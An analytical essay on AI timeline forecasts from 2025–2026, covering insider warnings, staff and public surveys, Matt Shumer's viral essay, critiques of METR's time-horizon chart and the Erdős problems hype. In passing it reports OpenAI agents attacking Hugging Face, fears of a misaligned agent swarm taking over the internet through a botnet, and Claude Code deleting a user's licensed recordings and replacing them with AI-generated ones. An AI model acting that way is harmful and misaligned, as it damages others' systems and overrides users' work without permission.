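An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Neither is the same as AGI, but they are easily confused with it. Isshiki's Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* put "AGI in 2031" in its headline, although May 2031 was the model's date for the automated coder. The article says the forecast was delayed because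 the model now allowed for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the dates earlier again, for two main reasons. New models had kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizon, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, and he now thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person one year, rather than three.

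Dividing the required length by three removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂3), which at four months each comes to a little over six months. So roughly a third of the shift from late 2029 to mid-2028 came from a judgment about how good the AI would have to be, and the rest from measurements of how fast it was improving.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were openly unhappy with this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the labs. They estimate how quickly the speedup minus 1 doubles, because a speedup of 1 means no help. An engineer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI today would work twice as fast after one doubling and three times as fast after two.

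The November revision relied on METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, with roughly 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (about 2^0.8). That would put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

But METR's plausible range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's part. At 1.2, there would be little reason to move a forecast by more than a year. The estimate also comes from one company, and Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own work up to September. The authors said they published in a hurry, and their date assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

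So the 2027 date is weaker than their unanimity suggests. The group's later dates of December 2025 did not prove that *AI 2027* had been hype, because the group moved its dates earlier again less than a year later. It has now moved them by years in both directions within 19 months, and could move them that much again.

### Employees speak up

Employees usually speak for themselves and about their own field, which can make their forecasts easier to grade. In May 2025 Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* to expect "real software engineering agents doing real work" by the end of the year. He was right. Altman's forecast about agents was nearly the same, but it included the claim that they would change the output of companies.

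The warnings of September 2026 are much harder to grade. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everybody "by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he also said this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press were afraid in private. The post drew more than 115 million views.

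Coxon was reporting what other people thought possible. He gave his own forecast on American television five days later, saying he expected AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" in the next six months to a year (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*). That period ends in September 2027, but the forecast will be hard to check because many people already find AI's capabilities scary and others never will.

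Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everybody at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". That period ends in 2036, several years after Coxon's "end of the decade", but press reports conflated the two. Joe Benton, another former Anthropic safety researcher, announced his departure three days after Coxon. According to the Associated Press, Benton wrote that many safety researchers felt trapped because if their companies stopped, less conscientious people would take their place.

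In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport, a skeptic, recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. If the story is accurate, the engineer was wrong by years. But it is hearsay about an unnamed person, so it is weak evidence against dated statements by named people.

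### Amodei's essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave no date for AGI. Amodei claimed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. This made him fear that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

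Amodei therefore proposed slowing down in three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with the same access as employees, labs in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. He immediately committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

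Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, but President Trump refused. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported other reactions ranging from "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to a complaint that only a complete stop would be enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares while telling investors of a $30 trillion market.

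A company can ask for limits on its own product without meaning it. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". If every company slows down together, the leader keeps its lead. Giving evaluators desks and badges when competitors don't is a better sign of sincerity, though it costs a company of Anthropic's size fairly little. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed laws with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

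### Tao Lin's end of 2027

The boldest recent forecast by an employee came in November from Tao Lin, who works on the team at Anthropic that blocks dangerous requests to Claude. In an interview with Palisade Research, a nonprofit that opposes building superhuman AI for now, Lin expected "broadly superhuman" AI in about 1.3 years, or around the end of 2027. He meant systems at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field, with programming, filmmaking and politics as examples. Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* makes clear that this was his personal forecast and not Anthropic's position. (The two dates don't quite agree. Counting 1.3 years from November gives early 2028, so Lin was either rounding or speaking some weeks before publication.)

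Lin also thought that nearly all humans would become permanently unemployable, but the headline of La Nación's *Un investigador de Anthropic advierte que la IA podría volver “inempleables” a los humanos en cuestión de meses* wrongly puts this within "a matter of months". When the interviewer asked whether it would happen in the next 15 months, Lin said no. He predicted a large gap between AI being able to replace everybody and actually doing so, because there aren't enough robots. He also gave a probability of perhaps 20 percent that AI would remove humanity "from the equation". Infobae's *Un investigador de Anthropic advierte que casi todos los humanos van a quedar sin trabajo para siempre* (2026) describes how this figure circulated as a forecast of extinction, although in the same answer Lin had called direct extinction less likely than a takeover that leaves most people alive.

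Even without exaggeration, his forecast means AI would have to surpass the best human director and the best politician within 13 months, in fields where computers can't grade the work. It gives a date specific enough for people to check the forecast at the end of 2027, which most of the autumn's warnings do not.

### What the staff expect, and what the public expects

Employees who give interviews may not be typical of their colleagues, so a survey of staff is a useful check. In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, and the pollster Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do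 at least 80 percent of their own current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) explains that the question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used it. The public could also answer "don't know", and between 12 and 21 percent did, depending on the question. The researchers left these answers out. Counting them would reduce the 39 percent to between 31 and 34 percent of everyone asked. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

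NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the public's figure rose to 44 percent in a second poll in late September. The Navier–Stokes solution and Coxon's resignation came between the two polls, but nobody has shown that either caused the rise. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so whether the solution already counts as a Nobel-level discovery is subjective.

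In April and May 2026, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gave far later dates. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 2047. The two surveys asked different questions, so the twenty-year gap doesn't necessarily mean that outsiders think the staff are wrong by that much.

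A Nobel-level discovery requires AI to excel once, in one field. The institute's milestone was AI that beats nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so a single occupation can delay it. If AI overtakes good accountants in 2028, good lawyers in 2032 and good diplomats in 2050, it doesn't reach the milestone until 2050. The two numbers also measure different things, since 91 percent is the share of staff who expect something by 2030, while 2050 is the median of a panel's dates. The panel's dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, so they exclude the chance that it comes later or never.

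One could therefore agree with both the staff and the panel, but not with both Lin and the panel. Lin's standard, the best expert in *almost* every field, requires more skill than the institute's and slightly less breadth, yet he expects AI to meet it about twenty years sooner.

Growth forecasts depend heavily on how they are obtained. Sacher and colleagues fed the answers into Anthropic's economic model and got US growth in 2030 of 5.4 percent for the median member of the public and 17.1 percent for the median employee. A team led by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve instead asked people directly what growth they expected. According to Klement's summary in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, only the AI industry specialists expected more than 4 percent a year, even if AI progressed rapidly. The model's 5.4 percent is therefore higher than what the public predicted when asked directly.

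### Whether insiders know better

People at the labs have advantages over outsiders. Anthropic's staff often try models before release and have larger budgets for using them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, thinks Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its employees may already be using AI the way other people will in 2028.

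The survey only partly supports the idea that access explains the gap. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* points out that staff and public largely agreed about what AI can do today. About a quarter of each group thought it could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study. If secret knowledge of better models made the difference, one would expect staff to rate present AI higher too. Staff and public disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Between 19 and 40 percent of the public, depending on the task, thought AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2 percent of staff.

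Americans who use AI regularly expect more of it. Among those who had never used it at work, 28 percent expected it to master at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 56 percent of regular users and 96 percent of Anthropic's staff. Regular use therefore accounts for at most 28 of the 68 points between non-users and Anthropic's staff, and probably for less, because people who expect a lot of AI are more likely to use it. The survey can't separate the possible causes of the other 40 points, which include access to unreleased models, working in a place where AI works unusually well, financial interest, and self-selection, since people who doubt that AI will transform the world rarely apply to Anthropic.

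Financial gain is the easiest explanation for these early dates to test, because some people gave up money. It is a poor explanation for Coxon, Kokotajlo or Lin. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and said that he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he still owns shares in OpenAI. Kokotajlo also risked his equity, and his dates are as early as anyone's. Lin still works at Anthropic, and his interview came out days before a share sale that raised $81.3 billion, the largest in history. But he called for cutting AI research to a quarter of its present pace and thought the public should be angry with him.

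Insiders who resign because AI might kill everybody are self-selected, since they must already believe in very capable AI. Their resignations show that some insiders are sincere, but not that they are typical or right. Insiders also disagree with one another. Yann LeCun, who spent years leading AI research at Meta, and Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, have both put human-level AI about a decade away.

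Sincere people can still be bad forecasters, so their record matters more than their motives. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code fits this if it is read as a forecast about Anthropic. Todd isn't neutral, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow.

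The AI Forecast Ledger gives a much worse impression, with only one of five settled forecasts correct. Five is a very small sample, and the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions. Its marking is also crude. The one forecast it counts as correct is Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had claimed only that the chance was at least 16 percent.

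Insiders have predicted AI's abilities well but its effects on jobs and companies badly. Geoffrey Hinton, then working for Google, said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Altman's prediction that agents would change the output of companies was also wrong. Douglas, who predicted only that agents would do real software work, was right.

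Good forecasters may not need to work inside a lab. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI and without access to unreleased models, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the spread of chatbots and much else surprisingly well.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts have underestimated AI progress at least as often as they have overestimated it, as Musk's failed dates did. In January, for example, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20 percent chance that it would stay below about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance that it would exceed 40. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Opus 4.6 then solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and by 5 March Cotra had given up on the forecast.

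In March the measured horizon was 12 hours, and it had become implausible that ten more months of progress would only double it to 24. The latest figure is close to 40 hours, the top of her range, so her forecast was too low but not badly wrong.

Professional forecasters have made larger errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same Olympiad gold medal. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning it by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI won it in July 2025. The people and the question were different, but this is a reason to treat the dates of 2047 and 2050 with some suspicion. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median estimate for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020 and had moved to 2033 by early 2026, TechBullion reports. Forecasters who use evidence well should move their estimates later about as often as earlier. The Metaculus estimate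 moved nearly four decades earlier in six years, so at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

Gary Marcus has made more dated predictions than most skeptics. On New Year's Day 2025 he predicted, contrary to Musk, that AGI would not arrive that year, and he was right. He also expected agents to be endlessly hyped and unreliable outside very narrow uses. He was mostly right about that too, although programming had become a fairly broad exception by December.

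Marcus's longer forecast is more likely to be wrong. In May 2022 he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that in 2029 AI would still fail at least three of five tests, but Musk never accepted. The tests were to explain what is going on in a film, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook competently in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI can already convert the proofs. It handles films and novels well, although it's debatable whether it answers questions about novels reliably. It writes far more than 10,000 lines of code, but not without bugs, and it can't cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus's forecast fails if AI passes three of the tests, and there are about three years left.

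LeCun's and Karpathy's predictions can't be checked until the mid-2030s, but a second bet by Marcus will be settled at the end of 2027. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, who had just left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks for AI, including a Nobel-calibre discovery and a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. If AI can do eight of them by the deadline, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage therefore needs at least a 20/22, or 91 percent, chance of winning to break even.

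## The essay "Something Big Is Happening"

On 10 February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs the startup OthersideAI, posted "Something Big Is Happening" on X. The essay is about 5,000 words long and written for people who don't follow AI, an audience that forecasts by lab insiders mostly don't reach. By 13 February it had more than 80 million views on X, according to @IT's *「今は嵐の前の静けさ」AI開発者が放つ警告* (2026), a Japanese summary.

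### The argument, step by step

*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), the shortened version of the essay that Fortune published, begins with February 2020, when a few people were worrying about a virus overseas and stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. Shumer thought AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid". The comparison encourages readers to distrust their own calm, but it isn't evidence that the alarm is justified, because false alarms seem overblown too. It also suggested too fast a pace. Covid changed daily life almost everywhere within weeks, whereas ten months after the essay, programming has changed enormously and most other work much less.

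Shumer's main evidence was his own job, where he wrote that he was "no longer needed" for the technical work. He said he would describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find the app finished. By his account, the AI wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked the buttons and fixed the problems it found, and the result was "usually perfect".

Shumer named no app and showed no code, so nobody could check his claim. It was still believable because well-known engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI had said much the same about their own coding a month earlier. Later evidence supports the claim that agents can build large things alone. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations of agents completing easily checked software tasks that would take people months or years. But "usually perfect" was an exaggeration.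 *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, whose author loves Claude Code, reports that the tool made three basic mistakes on the day of writing.

Shumer then cited METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes successfully half the time. According to @IT, he wrote that AI could handle tasks of about ten minutes a year earlier and five hours now, and that the figure was doubling roughly every seven months and speeding up. The ten-minute figure was wrong, since METR's estimate for o1, released in December 2024, is 40 minutes. Going from ten minutes to five hours in a year would also require doubling every two and a half months rather than every seven.

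His forecast has held up better than his account of the past. He expected AI to do days of independent work within a year, weeks within two years and months within three. If that means tasks that would take a person that long, the first prediction came true within nine months, going by METR's latest time horizon of about a working week. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from now on, it would pass four working weeks by February 2028 and three working months by February 2029.

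The essay then claimed that AI had begun to build AI. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called the new model the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". But OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, rated the model below the company's "High" level of capability at AI self-improvement. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) explained that the model had helped to manage deployments, find bugs and handle test results, as AI was already doing at other software companies. Rajat Kumar, a programmer who checked the essay claim by claim, compared this to using a compiler to build a better compiler (Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*). That was a fair description in February, but the essay's claim is stronger now that METR has found AI speeding up research at Anthropic, although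 Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own.

Finally, Shumer extended his argument from programming to all work done on a screen. He argued that labs had taught AI to code first because code helps them build AI, and that other fields were next. Lawyers, accountants and doctors, he wrote, were about to see AI outperform them at their own jobs. He said the people building AI expected this in one to five years, and some in less. Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*, quotes what Shumer wrote next: "I think 'less' is more likely."

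Shumer's prediction of less than a year, made in February 2026, must come true by February 2027. With two months left, it looks almost certain to fail for most of the professions he listed. In Fortune's reprint, the sentence ends "I see more disruption, and soon", which is too vague to be proven wrong.

Another of his forecasts has already proved wrong. He told readers that if AI "even kind of works" at something today, they could be "almost certain" that it would work nearly perfectly in six months. In March, OpenAI's agents could do some of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, but in October they still failed at more than half.

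Kahn expects AI to transform office work by 2029, but he thought the essay's weakest step was its inference from programming to other jobs. Labs can train coding agents automatically because computers can check code, but "there are no compilers for law", he said. Labs were instead paying millions to companies like Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and accountants to grade AI's answers.

Shumer could have cited GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, on which models released before February already matched human experts in many fields. Kahn discounted it because the experts grading the work agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them only 66 percent of the time. He concluded that an automatic check might be wrong a third of the time, which few companies could tolerate. But by that reasoning a second human expert would be wrong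 29 percent of the time, and companies routinely rely on human reviewers. Kahn's point about training is more convincing, because it explains why progress might be slower in law than in code.

### From X to the newspapers

Fortune published its version on 11 February, the day after the X post, and Kahn's rebuttal on the 12th. On the 13th, Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) described the essay as central to an "online existential crisis" among software engineers. A second rebuttal followed a week later. VibeCodeHQ's *Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening' Went Viral* adds that the commentator Matt Walsh shared the essay and that Megan McArdle wrote about it in The Washington Post.

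The shortened version of the essay in Fortune contains less evidence than the version on X. It leaves out the time horizon and the model that helped to create itself. It keeps Shumer's account of his own work, the Covid comparison, some remarks by other people in the industry, and a lot of advice.

Shumer's advice was mostly sensible. He told readers to pay for a good model, practise with it for an hour a day, use it on real work and build up some savings. In *Love It If We Made It*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler called the essay good mainly because ordinary people could digest it, unlike Dario Amodei's recent essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Shumer's essay also frightened people. In *The "world" according to AI pushers*, Haley Nahman recalled reading it in bed with "my chest tightening as I went".

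The view count is a poor measure of how many people read the essay. X adds a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether or not the user opens it, and the same person can count more than once. When Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported 33 million views, the post had 53,000 likes, or about one for every 620 views. Assuming, as a guess, that one view in twenty led somebody to read the essay, it had about 4 million readers by 13 February, which would still be a very large audience for 5,000 words about AI.

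Many writers treated the essay's views as a count of readers, downloads or users. Fanpage.it's *Cosa dice il saggio virale sull'IA* told Italians that 80 million people had read the essay in two days. Big Questions' *Something Big Is Happening*, the page for a podcast whose host read the essay aloud, said people had downloaded the essay 80 million times. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* equated 72 million views with more than a third of X's users. New York magazine's interview with Shumer, copied in QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), was more careful. It gave the figure of 73 million with a warning about X's "not-always-reliable metrics", though it got the essay's title wrong.

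### Shumer's interests and his own account

OthersideAI sells HyperWrite, an AI writing assistant. Kumar found that Shumer also runs an investment fund, Shumer Capital, and offers paid talks through a speaking agency. TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026) names two of the AI infrastructure companies he is backing, Etched and AgentRelay.

Shumer stood to gain from the essay because attention is valuable to an investor and paid speaker, and he advertised his X account as the place to learn which model was best. But Kumar's claim that "every dollar of AI hype flows toward his businesses" is too simple. HyperWrite depends on other companies' models, and those companies keep building similar features into their own products. TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening?* (2026), a summary of a discussion between the hosts of a technology show, describes this as pressure on Shumer's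 business. He also told readers to buy Claude or ChatGPT and didn't recommend HyperWrite.

Shumer's record is a better reason for caution. In September 2024 he released an open model called Reflection 70B and claimed it had some of the best benchmark results in the world. Independent researchers couldn't reproduce them. Some accused him of fraud and suspected that the model was a disguised commercial one. Shumer said he had got ahead of himself but, according to Kumar, never fully explained the discrepancies. These remain accusations, but they matter because the essay's main evidence was again Shumer's unsupported report of how well an AI had performed.

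Shumer said he wrote the essay for his parents. His father, a lawyer a few years from retirement, hopes to retire before AI changes the job, according to Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*, a digest of a Business Insider interview. Shumer told the interviewer that people deserved time to prepare "even if there is a 20% chance of this happening". Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI* quotes a follow-up post in which he denied wanting to scare anyone and wrote that a very weird new world might or might not be coming.

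This is much weaker than the essay, in which Shumer claimed to *know* that the next two to five years would be disorienting and told readers that no field was immune. A 20 percent chance of losing one's career would be reason enough to save money and learn the tools, so he could have given almost the same advice without the certainty. He also confirmed that AI had helped him write, which bothered some readers but doesn't affect whether he was right.

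### The critics

Gary Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype" in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. He objected mainly that Shumer gave no data on reliability. Shumer wrote that his apps were usually perfect, but didn't say how many he had built or how he had tested them. He also cited the time horizon without mentioning that it allows the AI to fail half the time.

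Marcus gave a good example of what was missing. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who is often optimistic about AI, had found Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted all the recordings of English speech sounds in her app, which she had obtained permission to use, and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were subtly wrong. A program that tested the app by clicking every button would have missed the error, because every button still played a sound.

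Marcus granted that something had changed and that the newest systems could now run with less supervision. A friend of his, a skilled programmer, had the same experience as Shumer "sometimes". The friend thought this made AI more dangerous, because people stop checking work that usually looks right.

Marcus was right that Shumer should have mentioned the failures, especially in an essay that told people to prepare to lose their jobs. But Marcus also objected that no AI can reliably do *every* five-hour task that humans can, and no individual human can do that either. An employer needs to know which tasks an AI is likely to fail and how much it costs to catch the failures. The similar growth at 80 percent success suggests that unreliability is a better reason to predict later dates than to predict no change.

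In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt*, Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026), who both work with the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted Shumer's description of what AI can do but attacked his tone. They feared that gloom would push legislators to restrict a technology that they said empowers everybody. They mentioned a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's fatal illness and get him the right care. They wanted "right to compute" laws that protect people's use of AI, tax credits for training workers, and school choice.

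Chilson and Frazier also accused Shumer of contradicting himself, because he wrote both that a few hundred researchers were shaping the future and that he was building whole apps from a few sentences. Both can be true, since a few hundred people can decide how capable the models are while millions decide what to make with them. Empowering people also doesn't protect jobs. If anyone can make an app by describing it, people with ideas benefit greatly, but people who make apps for a living have reason to worry. Chilson and Frazier may be right that fear leads to bad laws, but that doesn't make Shumer's forecast less likely to come true.

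### How much rests on METR's chart

The time horizon was the only systematic evidence in the full essay, and it had critics before Shumer used it. Witkin wrote the most thorough attack and concluded that the chart "cannot be saved".

Part of the problem is that the tasks are tidy. For example, a single mistake rarely ruins anything, and nothing changes unless the AI changes it. METR had pointed this out itself and rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". In its original study, which covered models up to early 2025, no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thinks that should have been the headline result, but it is weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are far better at everything METR measures.

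Some models may also have been trained on the answers. Of the 170 tasks behind the original chart, 97 came from a collection called HCAST, and about 34 percent of that whole collection has solutions on the internet. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks that METR used. Of those, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Memorised answers could inflate the scores, but they can't explain all the progress, because some of the huge projects that Redwood Research describes had no published solution.

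The human times are also not very reliable. METR used 286 successful attempts for the 97 tasks, or about three per task, and found most of its testers through its staff's professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. On jobs from METR's own codebase, its engineers finished 5 to 18 times faster than the testers.

METR also had few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged in January that even the enlarged collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models failed, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Shumer's "five hours" was an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR doubted the top of that range. A comment in the LessWrong forum discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* points out that the model succeeded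 on a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of the four-to-sixteen-hour ones. Longer tasks aren't generally easier, so the result must depend a lot on which few tasks METR had. The interval also doesn't cover errors in the human times.

The usual defence is that only the trend matters, because the doubling time stays the same if every human completion time is too long by the same factor. Witkin replies that the factor probably varies, because an expert may save little time on a one-minute task and a lot on a long one.

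The time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is log₂(720/4), or 7.5 doublings in 35 months, one every 4.7 months. Suppose experts would do the longest tasks ten times faster than METR's testers and the short ones no faster. The 12 hours would shrink to 72 minutes, leaving log₂(72/4), or 4.2 doublings, one every 8.4 months. Progress would still be exponential, but the horizon would take more than two and a half years to grow from 72 minutes to two working days. Shumer's "days within a year" would then be wrong if measured by an expert's time.

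So his dates depend heavily on the chart, but the rest of the essay depends on it very little. Fortune's version omits the chart and reaches the same conclusion. A chart of technical tasks also could not support his step from programming to all screen work. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* warned that many people wrongly read METR's study as a prediction that AI would be ready to automate much of the economy within five years. One of Witkin's readers replied that METR's follow-up work on other fields had probably refuted the idea that the trend exists only in software. Even METR's David Rein, in the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), saw "big questions" about how far the trend would continue.

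### The February sell-off and the Citrini scenario

The essay appeared while investors were selling shares in software and finance companies whose products AI might replace. It can't have started the selling, because Fortune's version, published the morning after the post, already mentions $1 trillion of software value lost "in just a week". That sentence is missing from the original passage as Kahn quotes it, so somebody added it for Fortune as another sign that AI is about to transform work, though prices only show what investors expected. Advisor Perspectives' *AI Panic Ignores Important Evidence* (2026) says the post struck a nerve amid huge sell-offs. The essay probably gained more from the falling market than it contributed to the fall.

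On Sunday 22 February, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its peak in October 2026. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI and spend much of the savings on more AI. The workers they lay off buy less, so sales fall, and companies cut costs by replacing more workers. Eventually people who used to be well paid can't afford their mortgages, and the trouble spreads to the banks. Citrini called this a scenario, not a prediction.

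The money that companies save goes to shareholders, AI suppliers, and customers through lower prices. The spiral can happen only if these recipients spend much less of it than the workers would have, and if the whole process moves faster than workers can find other jobs or governments can respond.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, attacked the assumption about speed. Its reply imitated Citrini's opening but used the real unemployment rate, 4.28 percent, and noted that job postings for software engineers were rising. The firm argued that companies adopt new technology gradually, and that if they all tried to replace workers at once, computing would become so expensive that many workers would be cheaper than AI.

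The last argument is the best, though the cost of a given level of AI ability has so far fallen quickly. The unemployment rate in early 2026 can't refute a story about 2028. Citadel's evidence on adoption was also weak, since its chart comparing AI with earlier technologies had only one data point for generative AI.

On Monday 23 February, shares in software, payment and delivery companies fell, and market reports blamed Citrini. IBM's shares fell 13 percent the same day. *The Scariest Chart in AI*, a newsletter, attributed that fall to Anthropic's announcement that Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still run on IBM's machines. That explanation is more convincing for IBM because it concerns the company's own business. For the other companies, nobody can separate Citrini's effect from that of other news using Monday's prices alone, because Citrini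 published while the market was closed and investors were reacting to a whole weekend's news when trading began.

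## Two demonstrations that both sides misreported

Readers couldn't check Shumer's apps because he never showed them. But anyone could inspect the solutions to mathematical problems that people at OpenAI described in October 2025 and the C compiler that people at Anthropic described in February 2026. Both results were real, but enthusiasts exaggerated them, and skeptics then dismissed far too much.

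### Ten "unsolved" problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and offered cash prizes for many of them. They were scattered across more than a thousand papers until the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Bloom marked each problem "open" or "solved", but the solutions were scattered too, so "open" meant only that he didn't know of one.

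In the autumn of 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of problem 339, which visitors to the site had been discussing. It found a published solution on the first attempt. Sawhney then began working with Mark Sellke, who had recently taken leave from a university post to work for OpenAI, as Scientific American reported. They asked GPT-5 to search the internet for solutions to each of the nearly 700 problems marked open.

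The claim became stronger as colleagues repeated it on X. On 11 October Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, joked that GPT-5 had solved a problem by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, described the ten as "10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had been open for decades, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Sellke's wording was accurate, but Weil's was wrong because all ten problems had already been solved.

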